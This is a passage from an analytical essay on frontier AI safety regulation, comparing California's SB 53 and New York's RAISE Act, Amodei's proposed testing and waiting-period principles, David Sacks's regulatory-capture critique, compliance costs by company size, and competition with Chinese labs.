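A law can remove that temptation, and a per-query cost hurts a lab much less when its rivals have to pay it too. Whether existing laws do this depends on what they require of labs.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models by August 2026. California's SB 53 was the first, and its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

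Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large developers | Large developers |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | The same |
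| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large developers, usually every three months | The same |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Help pay for the regulator | No | Large developers |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

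Nearly all the costs these two laws impose are review costs. Staff have to assess risks, write documents and report incidents, and most of that work costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The main exception is New York's charge to fund its regulator, which developers share. Neither law requires a lab to filter its training data, run a classifier on its traffic or wait before a release. The laws therefore protect a careful lab from competitors that would save money by skipping paperwork, which is cheap, but do much less to protect a lab that adopts the measures that are most expensive to take alone.

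Labs that already published frameworks and system cards have little more to do to comply. California accepts a system card as the report on a new model if it contains the required information, and Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California procedures in New York. If compliance took ten people who each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $4 million, a fifth of what the hypothetical lab pays for its cheap classifier.

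The rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks could matter more. If a lab promises a biology classifier in its framework, dropping the classifier without changing the framework violates the rule. But the lab can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it riskier to break a promise and may also encourage labs to promise less.

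The fines are small for companies of this size. The invented lab earns $1 million in gross profit about every nine hours. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter sales rate. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry either company more than the fines.

California's law could have imposed larger costs. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

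The European Union's AI Act requires developers to make disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei first proposed going well beyond disclosure in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He compared advanced AI with aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can be sold. He called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

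His November essay sets out five principles for a law:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees.
- Labs would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
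- A qualified agency could block training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles impose review costs, which a large lab can easily afford. By the earlier estimate, having four organisations test each of three models would cost about $5.8 million a year. Five evaluators inside the lab and five employees to work with them would cost another $4 million, at the same $400,000 per person.

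The last two impose delays, which can be far more expensive. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks that testing combined with the power to stop training would come close to a licence to train. He points out that OpenAI called for shared limits on the same day but didn't propose a waiting period or say who would enforce the limits. Labs already face some government delays. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Amodei wants a defined process for such decisions, which would at least let a lab plan for them.

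During the waiting period, a lab could still sell its new model but would lose the model's help with research for two or three months. That loss matters more as AI does more of the research. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every small improvement. The group supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

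A law would also have to cover rivals that buy access to the new model. Otherwise, a competitor could use it for research on the day it went on sale, while the lab that built it had to wait. Regulators would find compliance hard to check from outside, but evaluators inside the main labs could see which models the researchers were using.

The group disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle. It would prefer to cap the compute that labs spend on AI research, an option Amodei had also raised in September. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward labs for making models safer. A cap slows every lab that reaches it, however safe its models are, whereas a capability threshold mainly delays labs whose safety work has fallen behind. But a threshold requires someone to judge whether a lab's safety work is good enough, which is much harder than counting chips.

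### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and won't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

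The first part of his argument is sound economics. The table adds up the rough costs above and compares them with the revenue of three companies, the last of which is similar to Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales.

| Annual revenue | State laws only ($4 million) | With testing and evaluators ($13.8 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 8% | 28% |
| $500 million | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| $68 billion | 0.006% | 0.02% |

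Under the California and New York laws, a company with $50 million in revenue would owe only the basic duties, such as a short report and notice of serious incidents, even if it had trained a frontier model. It could hardly compete if it had to pay the full cost of compliance. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that cost is about the same share of revenue as the cheap classifier is for the invented lab.

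The laws also seem not to cover the custom models that Sacks mentions. California's definition of a frontier developer covers companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. At the chip prices used earlier, that much computing costs at least $120 million. A business that adapts someone else's model with a few thousand dollars of extra training uses far less than that.

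Sacks has a better case against a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the draft classified models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems and would eventually affect much smaller startups. A training run of that size can cost as little as $12 million, which many startups can afford, and the price will fall. Whether a bill would cost them much depends on what other conditions must be met before its duties apply.

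Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ creates the opposite problem. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more compute than that, so the reports California requires for each frontier model wouldn't cover them. A law could combine the lower threshold with the revenue test. That would include Anthropic's models and leave out most startups, but it would also leave out a company that had raised billions and had little revenue.

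According to Lawfare, startups aren't convinced that revenue thresholds protect them. They may have to pay lawyers to find out whether a law applies, and large customers may demand the same documents from them as from a big lab. Different rules in each state would multiply these costs. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which could be harder on a growing startup than a single national standard. States can limit the problem by keeping their rules similar, as New York did when it closely followed California.

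Exempting small companies also carries risks. Safety advocates who disagree with Sacks point to the dangers of smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. California's legislature acknowledged that such models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

Some critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite kind of capture, writing rules that are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the October draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might have made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The November principles are tougher. Their waiting period would fall hardest on labs with the best models, including Anthropic,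 so a company that only wanted to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to propose it. The testing requirements fit Sacks's charge better, unless the law exempts small companies or the government pays for the tests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. Europe's strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Liability helps small companies because those that harm nobody don't have to pay for a compliance team. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a startup careful if it couldn't pay for the damage. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence in court.

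### Rivals outside the law's reach

New York's law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state, wherever they are headquartered. A foreign lab that sells access there would have to comply if its models were large enough, but many aren't. Z.ai spent about $27 million on final training runs in the year to June 2025. If 10²⁵ FLOP costs at least $12 million, that money would buy little more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so all those runs together would have been well below the threshold. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a lab that publishes its weights and has no staff or property in the United States.

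In ordinary commercial competition, a rule that raised costs at all the American labs with closed models might drive few of their customers to Chinese open models, judging by how little price affected switching between closed and open models on OpenRouter. The makers of cheap models would be at greater risk of losing customers, because their customers care most about price.

Delay is a bigger concern. The AI Futures Project estimates that by the time AI research is fully automated, the waiting period would have used up about two months of the American lead over China, which is seldom more than 6–12 months. The United States would still be ahead but would have less time for any other delay. Amodei argues that the United States has time for reasonable precautions and can protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz agrees. A waiting period would also need limits on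 sales abroad, since a foreign lab that bought access to a new American model could immediately use it for research.

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than any lead the United States has. If he is right, no purely American rule could be enough, because American labs would fall behind before they finished the safety work. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but he opposes a pause. They disagree mainly about how much safety work remains. If a few extra months per model are enough, national laws can require labs to take them, but if the work takes many years, China has to slow down too.
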